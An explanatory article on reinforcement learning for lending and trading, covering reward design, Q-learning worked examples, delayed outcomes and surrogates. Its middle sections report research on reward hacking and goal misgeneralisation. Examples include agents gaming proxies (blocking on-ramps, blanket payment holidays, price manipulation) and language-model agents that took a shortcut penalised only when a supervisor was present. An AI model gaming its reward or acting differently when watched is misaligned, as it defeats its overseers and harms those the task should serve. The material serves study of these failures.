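# Reinforcement learning in lending and trading: reward design, delayed outcomes and learning the wrong objective

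## How lending and trading are set up as reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which software, called the agent, tries actions, receives a numerical score, and changes its behaviour to raise the total. Supervised learning, the more familiar branch, starts from examples labelled with the right answer, such as a file of old loans that records which ones defaulted. An agent gets only the score and has to find out by trial which actions raise it. *Reinforcement Learning* (Rubtsov, 2022), a primer for financial institutions, illustrates this with chess. A player who knows only the legal moves, and who wins or loses a dollar at the end of each game, can become good by playing a great many games, even though the payoff specifies only the goal and not how to reach it.

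Many financial decisions fit this pattern. A lender decides whom to lend to (approval), at what interest rate (pricing), up to what amount (credit limits), and whom to chase for missed payments, when and how (collections). A trading desk decides which offsetting positions to hold to reduce losses from price moves (hedging), and how to sell a large block of shares without driving the price down (execution). All six are forms of risk control because each sets how much the firm can lose as well as earn. Some such agents are already in use, including one for execution that Royal Bank of Canada launched in 2020.

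### A card limit reviewed every month

Card companies in the United States frequently use machine learning to raise customers' credit limits without a request, according to *Automated Credit Limit Increases and Consumer Welfare* (Bord, Kovacs and Moran, 2025). Slides for the same study (2026) report that 12% of US cards get an increase each year and that increases account for a third of new available credit. This machine learning doesn't have to involve reinforcement learning, but *AI-Powered Credit Limit Decisions for Revolving Credit* (Bousoulas and Grassitelli, 2025) gives an example that does. Bousoulas and Grassitelli work at Advanzia Bank in Luxembourg, and their agent reviews each customer's limit over 24 monthly steps.

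The **state** is the information available to the agent when it chooses an action. Here it is five numbers per customer: the current probability of default, the share of the credit limit in use, the three-month trend in that share, the limit as a fraction of the maximum allowed, and a cumulative twelve-month probability of default.

The **action** is one of ten multipliers for the limit, from 1.00 (no change) to 1.40. None is below 1, so the agent cannot cut a limit.

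The **policy** is the rule that turns a state into an action. For example, "Raise by 17% if default risk is low and usage is steady" could be part of a policy. A human credit officer also has a policy, whether or not it is written down.

The **reward** is the number the agent learns to make large, in this case expected interest revenue minus expected losses from default. The **return** is the sum of rewards over time, with later ones usually counted for less:

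G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The **discount factor** γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. It matters a good deal in lending, where the income comes early and the losses come late. With a monthly γ of 0.99, a default that costs 300 in 24 months counts as a loss of 236 today. With a γ of 0.90 it counts as 24, and with a γ of 0 the agent considers only the current month's reward.

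### One step of Q-learning

Q-learning is a standard way to find a good policy, and both of the card-limit studies discussed here build on it. The agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return it will collect if it takes action a in state s and then chooses the best-looking action every time after that. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

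Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and "max" is the highest estimate among the actions a′ available in that state. The term in brackets is the error, which is the difference between the estimate of the action's value based on this step and the agent's previous estimate. The learning rate α sets the fraction of this difference to add to the previous estimate.

Suppose a low-risk customer owes 500 on a limit of 1,000. The agent estimates the value of raising the limit at 40 and of leaving it alone at 38, so it raises the limit. The lender earns 6 in interest that month, and the best estimate in the customer's new state is 50. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the updated target is 6 + 0.99 × 50 = 55.5, which is 15.5 above the old estimate. The agent adds a tenth of that difference, so its estimate for raising the limit goes from 40 to 41.55.

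Suppose instead that the customer defaults that month and the bank loses 300 of the 500. The account closes, so there is no future value to add. The error is −300 − 40 = −340, and the estimate drops from 40 to 6. Because of one default, leaving the limit alone, with an estimate of 38, now looks far better for every customer in that state. A smaller α would make the drop smaller, but the agent would also learn more slowly from good months.

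The "max" is known to overestimate values when the estimates are noisy. If all ten multipliers are truly worth 40 but the estimates range from 31 to 52, the update uses 52, which is 12 too high. Bousoulas and Grassitelli use double Q-learning, which reduces this bias by picking the action with one set of estimates and valuing it with another. Their estimates come from neural networks because five continuous numbers give far too many states for a table.

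### A trader's inventory

A market maker quotes a price at which it will buy and a slightly higher one at which it will sell, aiming to earn the difference. It risks having only one of the two orders fill, as *Market Making with Deep Reinforcement Learning from Limit Order Books* (2023) explains. Suppose a share is worth 100.00 and the market maker offers to buy 100 shares at 99.95 and sell 100 at 100.05. If both orders fill, it makes 10. If only the buy order fills and the price falls to 99.50, it holds 100 shares at a loss of 45.

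In market making, the state has to include the inventory as well as the market's current quotes. *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications* (2024) traces that choice to the first paper in the field, by Chan and Shelton in 2001. In *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent chooses how far from the market to place each quote, buy and sell, and how much of the inventory to hedge.

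Rewards differ more, mostly in their timing. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the cash exchanged in each trade as the reward, plus a final reward that depends on the state at the close. Under this scheme, the purchase above scores −9,995 immediately, and a final reward that valued the shares at 99.50 would add 9,950. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* instead values the inventory at every step. Buying the shares at 99.95 when they are worth 100.00 then scores +5, and the fall to 99.50 scores −50 when it happens. Both schemes total −45, but the second lets the agent learn much sooner which step caused the loss.

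*Reinforcement Learning-Based Market Making as a Stochastic Control* (2025) surveyed reward designs, almost all of which start from profit and loss, the change in a trading position's value over a period. They then add a penalty for holding inventory, a running charge for liquidating it, or both. In *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Spooner and Savani designed a reward specifically to control inventory risk, and their agent beat simple benchmark strategies in a simulated market.

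### A loan of 1,000

The simplest lending problem has one decision in it. A lender can advance 1,000. If the borrower repays, the lender earns 150. If the borrower defaults, the lender loses 600. Write p for the probability of default, the estimated chance that the borrower will fail to repay. Then

expected profit = 150(1 − p) − 600p = 150 − 750p

which is zero at p = 20%. An applicant at 10% is worth 75 to the lender, and one at 30% is worth −75.

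The 600 reflects the loss given default, the share of the amount owed that the lender never recovers, here 60%. Banks compute expected loss as probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default, where exposure is the amount the borrower owes at the time of default. Exposure is harder to estimate for a credit card than for a loan of fixed size, because a customer in trouble may draw on the rest of the limit before defaulting. *Optimizing Credit Limit Adjustments Under Adversarial Goals Using Reinforcement Learning* (Alfonso-Sánchez, Solano and colleagues, 2023) follows the banking rule of adding a fraction of the unused limit to the balance. With a balance of 400, a limit of 1,000 and a fraction of one half, exposure is 700. If the probability of default is 5% and the loss given default is 60%, the expected loss is 21. Raising the limit to 1,200 increases the expected loss to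 24, even before the customer spends anything more.

Deciding whether to grant a loan requires the payoffs as well as a prediction of p. *Reinforcement Learning in Credit Scoring and Underwriting* (Kiatsupaibul, Chansiripas and colleagues, 2024) separates the prediction, which it calls scoring, from the decision, which it calls underwriting, and writes the reward in the same form as the formula above. (Its simulated loans gain 0.2 or lose 0.8, so they also break even at p = 20%.) When every loan has identical terms, the distinction hardly matters, because ranking applicants by expected profit gives the same order as ranking them by p. When terms vary, the two rankings can differ. An applicant at p = 15% who would pay 300 in interest has an expected profit of 0.85 × 300 − 0.15 × 600 = 165, more than twice that of the safer applicant at 10% on the standard terms. The higher rate may also change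 p itself, and a forecast made at the old rate does not account for that.

### One-off choices, sequences and the price of finding out

Granting a loan is a one-off choice, because the borrower repays or doesn't and the next applicant is somebody new. Such a problem is called a bandit, after the slot machine, because the agent must learn which lever pays but pulling a lever doesn't change the machine. Setting a credit card limit is a sequence of decisions, because a raise this month changes what the customer owes next month. Researchers often use the simpler bandit version. *Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing of Consumer Credit* (2022) reviewed learning papers on credit pricing and found none that let the current price affect later states.

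It can be hard to tell whether a lending task is sequential. In a study by Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues, which uses data from the Latin American app Rappi, an agent goes through a portfolio one customer at a time and decides whether to raise each customer's credit limit. The state includes a running total of the extra money the company must set aside against losses, which makes the task look sequential. But the reward for each customer is just the difference in that customer's expected three-month profit with and without the raise, and does not include the running total. The task is therefore a series of separate choices, because the best action for one customer does not depend on what the agent did with the others.

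Whether the problem is set up as a bandit or as a sequence of decisions, the agent has to divide its actions between exploitation, taking the action with the best estimate so far, and exploration, trying other actions to improve the estimates. Q-learning agents usually explore by acting at random some fraction of the time. Bousoulas and Grassitelli start their Q-learning agent at 100% random actions and lower that share to 5% over the first 350 of 500 training runs.

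Exploration costs a lender money. Suppose its records put the default probability for some group of applicants at p = 25%. A lender that only exploits refuses them all. Each trial loan would lose 37.50 on average if the estimate is right. But if the true figure is 10%, each refusal gives up an average profit of 75, and the lender will keep refusing until it tests its estimate. Kiatsupaibul and colleagues argue that ordinary credit scoring behaves like a purely exploiting agent. They simulated such an agent, which lends to the ten most promising of every hundred applicants, and compared it with two that explore. One of these, Thompson sampling, draws a set of default rates at random from those the evidence still allows and lends as if they were true. The other weighs the profit a loan gives up against the information it would bring. Both did better than the exploiting agent when the simulated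 borrowers defaulted as the agents' statistical model assumed. With more complicated borrowers, the weakness of that model became the main problem.

### Live customers, simulated ones and old records

An agent can learn from live trials, but Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues ruled them out for Rappi's cards because seemingly random changes to credit limits would mean treating customers badly, and each result would take three months to arrive.

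A simulator removes both objections. Bousoulas and Grassitelli simulate customers with a handful of equations. The share of the limit in use grows with the limit and with default risk, and the share the bank recovers after a default shrinks as the limit grows. On 1,000 such customers, the double Q-learning agent earned €349,000 over 24 months. An actor–critic agent, in which one network picks actions and another scores them, earned €312,000. A conventional optimiser that worked directly from the equations earned €458,000. The actor–critic agent lost more at the start but settled at about €27,000 a month, against €24,000 for the double Q-learning agent, so at those rates it would overtake in another year or so. These results don't show whether real cardholders follow the equations.

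The third source is records of past decisions and their outcomes. Offline reinforcement learning trains on these records without trying anything new, so people's reasons for those decisions affect what it learns. It also cannot learn about actions nobody took. Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues built their simulator from Rappi's history, in which almost every customer who got a credit limit increase got the same percentage. The data didn't show how customers respond to larger or smaller increases, so the agent could only choose that increase or none.

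### Four difficulties with the score

Even the loan of 1,000 produces a reward that is hard to learn from. The reward comes late, and the lender makes many more decisions before it finds out whether it has earned 150 or lost 600. It is partly unseen, because an applicant whom the lender refuses can neither repay nor default. The lender's own policy also influences it, since past approvals determine who is in the records, and present terms affect how much people borrow and whether they can repay. Finally, the reward is noisy. A hundred loans at p = 10% should earn an average of 75 each, but 13 defaults instead of the expected 10 would not be unusual and would cut the average to 52.50.

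## What it means to learn the wrong objective

Any of these difficulties can give an agent a policy that someone has good reason to object to. For example, a lending agent might stop approving a group of good borrowers after a few bad loans. A collections agent whose reward falls with every loan that goes 90 days into arrears might give payment holidays (agreed pauses in repayment) to almost every struggling borrower. A trading agent that learned in a rising market to buy whatever has just gone up might keep doing so after prices start to fall. Another trading agent might make its profit by manipulating prices.

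These cases look alike from outside, but they need different remedies. The lending agent needs more data, the collections agent needs a different reward, and the trend follower needs training in more kinds of market. The manipulator may be doing what its owner wants, in which case someone other than the owner has to fix the problem.

The lending agent has made an ordinary estimation error and, like the purely exploiting lender described earlier, cannot correct it while it keeps refusing to lend to the group. About 7% of groups with a true default rate of 10% would have three or more defaults in their first ten loans, enough to make lending to them look unprofitable. Nothing is wrong with the reward, since a better-informed agent with the same reward would lend.

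### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the reward as written while doing worse on the intended objective, which is what the people who deploy the agent want from it. The written reward is then a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of that objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) for its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

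J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, some change of policy, here from π′ to π, raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. Suppose 100 borrowers are in difficulty. If staff negotiate with each of them, 30 reach 90 days in arrears and the lender eventually loses 18,000. If everyone gets a payment holiday, none reach 90 days in arrears during the period the score covers, but the lender eventually loses 24,000. Switching from negotiation to payment holidays therefore improves the score but increases the lender's losses by 6,000.

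A reward can leave something out without being hackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the reward covers only the attic and the bedroom, the robot can never score higher by choosing rooms that are worth less to the owner. If it covers only the attic, the robot scores 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would rather have those two clean.

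That robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but once an agent can also choose at random, hackability becomes very hard to avoid. Suppose that for each overdue account a phone call recovers 100, a letter recovers 40 and doing nothing recovers 0, while the proxy scores them 100, 60 and 0. The proxy ranks the three actions correctly, but an agent that phones a random half of the borrowers and ignores the rest averages 50 on both recovery and score. Switching from that policy to letters for everyone raises the score to 60 and cuts the recovery to 40.

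Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If the agent may use any policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for all policies. This is because a policy's return depends linearly on how often the agent takes each action in each state. Mixing two policies, as in the phone-call example, therefore mixes their returns in the same proportions, so a proxy that gets the relative differences between policies' returns wrong will also rank some policies wrongly. Restricting the agent to policies that score close to the best doesn't prevent this.

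If the agent is limited to a finite list of policies, some proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward is unhackable, provided the policies' visit counts, which record how often each state and action comes up, do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added this condition when it corrected the original theorem.

A proxy is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies wrongly, but training may never go near that pair. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

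### Worse than the policy it replaced

If nearly every proxy is hackable, the definition does little to distinguish usable proxies from bad ones. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts instead from a base policy, such as current human practice. It counts a reward as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward across the states and actions that arise under the base policy. It defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns a lower true return than the base policy.

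The collections reward is a good example. As long as staff grant payment holidays sparingly, fewer accounts in arrears usually means smaller losses. The correlation breaks down when an agent grants holidays to everyone, which the staff never did.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five environments, including a traffic simulator in which the agent controls a few cars among many human drivers. The true objective was to cut total commuting time, and the proxy was average speed. The agent trained on the proxy blocked the on-ramps, so the motorway ran freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. Its true return was −57,380, compared with −2,280 for the base policy and −930 for an agent trained on the true reward. The proxy-trained agent did worse than the base policy in all five environments. Penalising that agent for entering situations that were rare under the base policy raised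 its traffic return to −1,150, better than the base policy.

This definition doesn't require an agent to be optimal. If the collections agent lost 17,000, it would not be hacking, because the staff lost 18,000, even if a better policy would have lost only 10,000. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, also argue against measuring harm from the best possible result, since an agent can fall short of that and still do good. Their threshold is the value attained if nobody deploys the agent. For a lender whose staff would otherwise have kept doing the work, that is much the same as Laidlaw's base policy. For a new product that no human has run, the comparison is with not offering it.

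### A habit that outlasts its market

Profit and loss may be the right reward for the trend follower. The trend follower's problem is goal misgeneralisation, which means learning, from a correct reward, a habit that worked in training but fails in new conditions. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with a video game that rewarded the agent only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

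Langosco and colleagues suggest two conditions are necessary for a system to learn the wrong objective. Training must be varied enough to teach real skill, and some other objective must match the reward in training but not later. "Buy what has gone up" could be such an objective, because in a rising market it pays well and is easier to learn than which shares are worth owning. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. The equivalent for a trading system would be to include some falling and sideways markets in training, though 2% might not be enough.

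Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new conditions, meaning that it could do the task after a little more training. One of their agents had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When paired with a partner that always took the wrong order, it followed that partner and accumulated penalties, though it could have avoided almost all of them by standing still. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which they count as a failure of skill.

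This suggests testing the trend follower by retraining it briefly on falling prices. If it soon trades well, it already had the skill but was using it to pursue the wrong objective. If it has to start almost from scratch, it had only learned to trade in one kind of market. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) adds a second check by scoring the agent on the suspected objective, even though training never used it. For the trend follower, that would mean measuring how closely its positions still follow recent price moves after the market has turned. Lucky trades can also reinforce bad habits, because training on realised profit alone can favour policies that exploit volatility (*Trade-R1*, 2026).

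### Profit at other people's expense

Suppose the manipulating agent earns the firm 10,000 and costs other traders 12,000. If the firm cares only about its own profit, the reward matches the intended objective and neither definition of reward hacking applies. If the firm wants lawful profit, the same behavior is reward hacking, because the reward doesn't account for whether the profit is lawful.

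So the label depends on whose objective counts as the true one. Skalse and colleagues discuss the broadest choice, human values in general, and conclude that a reward for a narrow task will invariably be a hackable proxy for them. Almost any trading reward is hackable by that standard. Cases where the firm itself is content are still worth treating separately, because the firm then has no reason of its own to change the reward.

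*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sorts surprising behaviour partly by whether the agent games its reward or breaks a constraint that the designers took for granted, though these categories overlap somewhat. Market manipulation could fit either category, because the reward doesn't penalise it and the simulated market in which the agent trained may have had no regulator.

### Comparing the agent with the best policy

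Calculating the best policy for the reward as written, and comparing the agent's policy with it, can distinguish cases that look identical. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) illustrates this with a Q-learning agent on a grid of 25 squares. The goal is eight steps from the start and gives a reward of 10, each earlier step gives −0.1, and the discount factor is 0.95. Falling into either of two pits, each four steps from the start, ends the episode. The pits normally give −10, but Jueng changed this to a reward of 5 and then 20. With each of these rewards, the trained agent walked into a pit in all ten runs.

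Going to the goal returns 0.95⁷ × 10 minus the discounted step penalties, or 6.38. Walking into a pit with a reward of 5 returns 0.95³ × 5 minus three steps' discounted penalties, or about 4.00. Going to the goal is therefore still the best policy, but the agent failed to find it because the pit is closer and ends the episode before the agent can discover anything better. If the pit's reward is 20, walking into it returns 16.86 and is the best policy for that reward. The two options are equal when the pit's reward is 7.774. More exploration would help the agent when the pit's reward is 5, but when it is 20, more exploration would only strengthen the agent's preference for the wrong outcome. Jueng reports first misreading the +5 case as reward hacking.

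The same comparison sorts the four financial agents:

| Agent | Best policy for the reward as written | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Lender | Lend to the group | Refuses it, and earns less reward than it could |
| Collections | Holidays for everyone | The same, and the firm loses |
| Trend follower | Follow trends while prices rise, then stop | Follows trends throughout |
| Manipulator | Manipulate | The same, and the firm gains while others lose |

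The trend follower passes if the comparison covers only the market it trained in, so the calculation has to be repeated for new conditions. The comparison also can't distinguish the collections agent from the manipulator, because that difference depends on who bears the loss.

In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, Wong and Campajola (2026) applied the method to a trading problem with a known solution. Their agent plays a broker that takes clients' orders and offloads the resulting inventory in the open market. They checked that the reward matched the broker's expected payoff. With a single well-informed client, one type of neural network came close to the best policy. When they added random orders from uninformed clients, all the agents they tested stayed inaccurate. The fault lay in the learning, because the part of the agent that estimates values could not reliably rank similar actions.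 Networks of the same design could approximate the right actions when trained on them directly, at least in the simpler version. A trading desk that saw only the poor results might have changed a reward that was already correct.

Lenders rarely have an exact solution to compare an agent against, but a strong benchmark can help show how much of its shortfall is a failure to learn. In Bousoulas and Grassitelli's card-limit simulation, the conventional optimiser earned €109,000 more than the double Q-learning agent. At least that much of the agent's shortfall was a failure to learn, though the reward may also have been flawed. However, the optimiser relied on the simulator's equations, so it would be a poor benchmark if those equations modelled customers badly.

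### Other ways of drawing the lines

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, separate these failures differently, using "reward hacking" for behaviour that they trace to a lack of exploration. They trained language models in small text-based grids. On a racetrack that rewards crossing arrows, the models stepped back and forth over one arrow and collected a reward of about 22, against an estimated maximum of about 50. By Jueng's test that is an exploration failure. In another grid, however, the reward as written favours a shortcut that is penalised only when a supervisor is present. The largest model took the shortcut and collected a reward of about 40, roughly the estimated maximum, while its hidden safety score was about 25.

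Good behaviour can also be misleading. In one test from the same study, a model scored highly for not avoiding shutdown, but only because it treated the shutdown square as an item to collect.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, treats reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation as the same thing, and says that hacking occurs wherever the proxy greatly overestimates the true reward for some state and action. By that standard, a collections reward that greatly overestimates the value of payment holidays counts as hacked even if no agent has granted one. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for behaviour in training and uses "specification gaming" for similar behaviour after deployment.

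Researchers also disagree about how to classify reward tampering, in which an agent corrupts the process that produces its reward. Skalse and colleagues class it as a special case of reward hacking, whereas *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says it can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. The paper adds that an agent can have a faulty reward and also generalise badly from it.

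Cases are hardest to classify when the agent changes its own conditions. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more are left standing. While the agent was still unskilled, chopping faster always increased its reward. Once it could clear the forest, its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to chop less. They call this goal misgeneralisation, treating the agent's earlier experience as the training conditions. It could equally be classified as estimation error, since the agent had little experience of a nearly empty forest before it cleared the trees.

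## Late outcomes and the early signals used in their place

The collections agent that grants payment holidays to everyone scores well because it is scored before the losses occur. Delay is the time between a decision and its outcome. It differs from rarity, which means that the outcome seldom happens, and from noise, which means that identical decisions turn out differently, although many loans have all three. A fraudster who empties an account overnight causes a rare loss with little delay. A lender that grants 10,000 loans this month, each with a default probability of p = 10%, can expect about 1,000 defaults. That is plenty for estimating the default rate, but if they all occur in month 24, the lender will see none of them until then. Granting more loans would reduce the effect of noise and provide more examples of a rare outcome, but it wouldn't make any outcome arrive sooner.

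### Tracing a loss to a decision

Suppose a lender reviews a customer's card limit every month, and after the 24th review the customer defaults and the lender loses 300. The cause may be a raise in month 3, a later raise, or something other than the raises. Working out how much of a late reward belongs to each earlier action is called the credit assignment problem ("credit" here means praise or blame). Earlier decisions also affect later ones. *The Art and Science of Decision Making* (2024), a practitioner's article on credit policy, points out that a higher limit may raise the predicted probability of default, which influences later decisions on pricing and limits.

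Q-learning handles late rewards by bootstrapping, which means updating the estimate for each decision using the estimate for the next. When a customer defaults, the loss changes only the estimate for the last decision. The next customer who follows the same path changes the estimate for month 23, the one after that changes the estimate for month 22, and so on. Each update closes only a fraction α of the gap between an estimate and the one after it. With α fixed at 0.1 and no discounting, about 240 identical customers must default before the estimate for month 1 reflects half the loss. If the agent instead averages all its experience equally, by setting α to 1/n for the nth customer, about ten billion must default. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that the number of updates needed for this kind of learning can grow exponentially with the delay.

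The agent could instead use Monte Carlo learning, which waits for each customer's whole return and then corrects all 24 estimates at once. The loss then affects the month 1 estimate immediately, but so does everything else that happened to the customer over the two years. Even for the single loan of 1,000 at p = 10%, returns have a standard deviation of 225 around their average of 75. To measure a difference of 10 in average return between two actions with a standard error of 5, the agent would need about 4,000 loans for each action.

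### Moving the reward to the decision

Arjona-Medina and colleagues' method, RUDDER, tries to remove the delay by paying out the reward earlier. A neural network studies completed histories and learns to predict the final return at every step. The change in the prediction then becomes the reward for that step. In the ideal case,

expected new reward at step t = q(sₜ, aₜ) − q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

where q is the expected original return, given the state, the action and the current policy. Suppose the predicted return is 75 when the lender issues a card, 30 after it raises the limit, −300 after the customer misses a payment, and −600 after the default. The new rewards are 75, −45, −330 and −300, which add up to the −600 that the lender actually made. The raise costs 45 because it lowered the expected return by that much. The missed payment was worse than expected, but for other customers things go better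 than expected, and on average these surprises cancel. The agent can therefore judge the raise by its immediate reward alone.

Redistributing the reward does not change the best policy, because the total reward for every history stays the same. If the predictions are off, a correction at the end restores the total, but that part of the reward is still delayed. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that the method can also introduce spurious rewards.

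The researchers first tested RUDDER on small artificial tasks. In one, an agent on a grid could collect small rewards for running away from a bomb, or could go to the bomb first and have an even chance of a reward of 1,000 at the end. RUDDER learned to go to the bomb much faster than the standard methods, and its lead widened as the delay grew. Across 52 Atari games, it learned faster than the baseline on 32 and more slowly on 20, and it finished with higher scores on 29.

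Later researchers tried simpler ways to divide up a return. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several, including one that gives every step an equal share. That method would assign 12.50 of the card customer's 300 loss to each month, even months in which the lender left the limit alone. Over many customers, decisions that often come before defaults are still assigned more of the losses.

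A game-playing agent can complete thousands of games in a day, but a lender with two-year accounts has to wait two years for its first completed histories. Reward redistribution helps the lender learn more from old accounts, but it can't show how this year's accounts will end.

Potential-based shaping adds an early reward and leaves the late one in place. The designer gives each state a score Φ, called its potential, and adds

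γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′. Say an account in good order has a potential of 0, one with a missed payment has −200, and a closed one has 0. With γ = 1, the agent loses 200 as soon as the customer misses a payment. It gets the 200 back if the customer catches up, and also if the customer defaults, when the real loss arrives. Over the whole life of the account the additions sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. No action can change that number, so the additions can't change which policy is best.

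The cancellation fails if scoring stops while accounts are still open. The potential on the last day then stays in the total, and the agent gains by making accounts look healthy on that day. Even when the cancellation works, the original reward arrives as late as before. In another of Arjona-Medina and colleagues' tasks, the right opening moves gave an immediate reward of −50 and a reward of 150 at step 20, while any others gave an immediate reward of 50. RUDDER learned the right moves faster than shaping with any of three different potentials.

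### Deciding while outcomes are outstanding

With one-off loans, the lender knows which decision each outcome belongs to, but it has to go on making decisions before the outcomes arrive. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, work out what this costs. They measure it as regret, the reward an agent gives up compared with always taking the single best action. If outcomes come from a fixed distribution, then

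expected regret with delay ≤ expected regret without delay + Σ Δᵢ E[Gᵢ*]

Here Δᵢ is how much worse action i is, on average, than the best action, and Gᵢ* is the largest number of outcomes from action i that are outstanding at any one time. Suppose a lender makes 100 loans a month to a group with p = 25%, losing an average of 37.50 on each, and every outcome takes 24 months to arrive. At most 2,400 outcomes are outstanding at once, so the delay adds at most 90,000 to the lender's regret, however long it keeps lending.

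If outcomes can change in any way, including the worst possible way for the agent, the delay multiplies the bound on regret, which becomes (G + 1) × f(n / (G + 1)). Here G is the expected maximum number of outstanding outcomes, and f(n) is the bound for n decisions without delay. When f grows with the square root of n, 2,400 outstanding outcomes make the bound 49 times as large. Real borrowers fall between these two cases, since the economy changes, but not always in the way that is worst for the lender. The formulas are only upper limits, and Joulani and colleagues did not prove that an agent that sees only the results of its own actions must do this badly.

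The additive bound assumes that the length of the delay doesn't depend on the outcome, which is false for most loans. A loan that defaults in month 6 has a known outcome then, but a loan that is repaid may not have one until month 24. In the seventh month of a new product, every loan with a known outcome is a default. An agent trained only on those loans would learn to predict that nobody repays, while one that counts every open loan as a success would overestimate repayment.

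Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem*, note that rewards in lending often come late, but they assume immediate rewards in their model because methods for dealing with delay already exist. This is reasonable for their subject, loans whose outcomes the lender never sees because it refused them. But someone using such an agent on real loans couldn't simply add Joulani and colleagues' method and keep the additive guarantee.

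### Discount factors and cut-offs

With a monthly discount factor of 0.95, a loss in month 24 counts at only 29% of its size, since 0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.29. A lender whose funding costs 8% a year should count that loss at 86%, which corresponds to a monthly factor of about 0.994.

Discounting too heavily can reverse a decision. Suppose that raising a customer's limit earns 8 a month in interest for 24 months and adds an expected loss of 250 in month 24. Without discounting, the raise loses 58. At the lender's true cost of money, it loses 37. With a monthly γ of 0.95, the interest is worth 108 and the loss only 73, so the raise appears to gain 35. An agent trained with that γ will learn to make such raises, and better training will make it do so more consistently.

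Designers sometimes choose a low discount factor γ to make learning easier, because distant rewards are noisy and slow to reach early decisions. But γ also sets how much later outcomes count, so a value chosen for this reason can misstate what the lender wants.

Scoring an agent only up to a fixed date is a cruder form of discounting that gives full weight to outcomes before the date and none to those after it. Over its first 12 months, the same raise earns 96 and costs nothing. A lender can account for later losses by adding an estimate of them at the cut-off, but the agent's score then depends on how accurate the estimate is.

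### A default rate that falls as lending grows

Late losses can also distort a score that has no explicit cut-off. Suppose 15% of a lender's loans default, always in month 6, and the number of new loans grows by 20% a month. If it made 1,000 loans six months ago, it makes 2,986 this month. This month's defaults are 15% of the older, smaller group, or 150. Dividing them by this month's loans gives a default rate of

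0.15 / 1.2⁶ = 5.0%

An agent scored on that rate can lower it by growing the loan book. If growth stops, the rate rises to 6% the next month and 15% after six months, so the agent's score gets worse even though the borrowers are no worse than before.

The agent can even gain by lending to worse borrowers, if that makes its lending grow faster. If it loosens its standards so that 25% of loans default and new lending grows by 40% a month, then after six months the measured default rate is 0.25 / 1.4⁶ = 3.3%, which is lower than before. Yet the average loan of 1,000, on the terms described earlier, has gone from earning 37.50 to losing 37.50.

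The lender can fix this by grouping loans by the month it made them and dividing each group's defaults by that group's size. This gives the correct 15% or 25%, but only after six months. To get an answer sooner, the lender needs an early measurement that predicts the defaults.

### When an early signal is good enough

An early signal, which statisticians call a surrogate, is an outcome seen soon, such as a missed first payment, that is used in place of a later one. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which covers how companies judge their experiments, describes the simplest way to use one, in which a company multiplies the short-run effect on a measure by a conversion factor to estimate the long-run effect on the same measure.

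Such an estimate can be badly wrong if the action affects the final outcome in ways that the signal doesn't reflect. Prentice stated the condition that rules this out in 1989. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) writes it as

A ⊥ Y | S, X

where A is the action, Y the final outcome, S the early signal and X what the lender knew about the borrower beforehand. In words, once the lender knows the signal and the borrower's characteristics, knowing which action it took doesn't help to predict the final outcome.

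Athey and colleagues built on this condition with the surrogate index, which is the average final outcome for each combination of signal and characteristics:

μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

The lender estimates μ from old records with known final outcomes, then uses it to score new cases where only the early signals are known. Suppose past borrowers who missed their first payment lost the lender 300 on average, while the rest earned it an average of 90. The lender then sends a text-message reminder to a random half of its new borrowers, and 6% of them miss the first payment, compared with 10% of the other half. The average index value per loan is 0.10 × (−300) + 0.90 × 90 = 51 without the reminder and 66.60 with it. The reminder appears to be worth 15.60 a loan, and the lender has this estimate after a month or two instead of two years.

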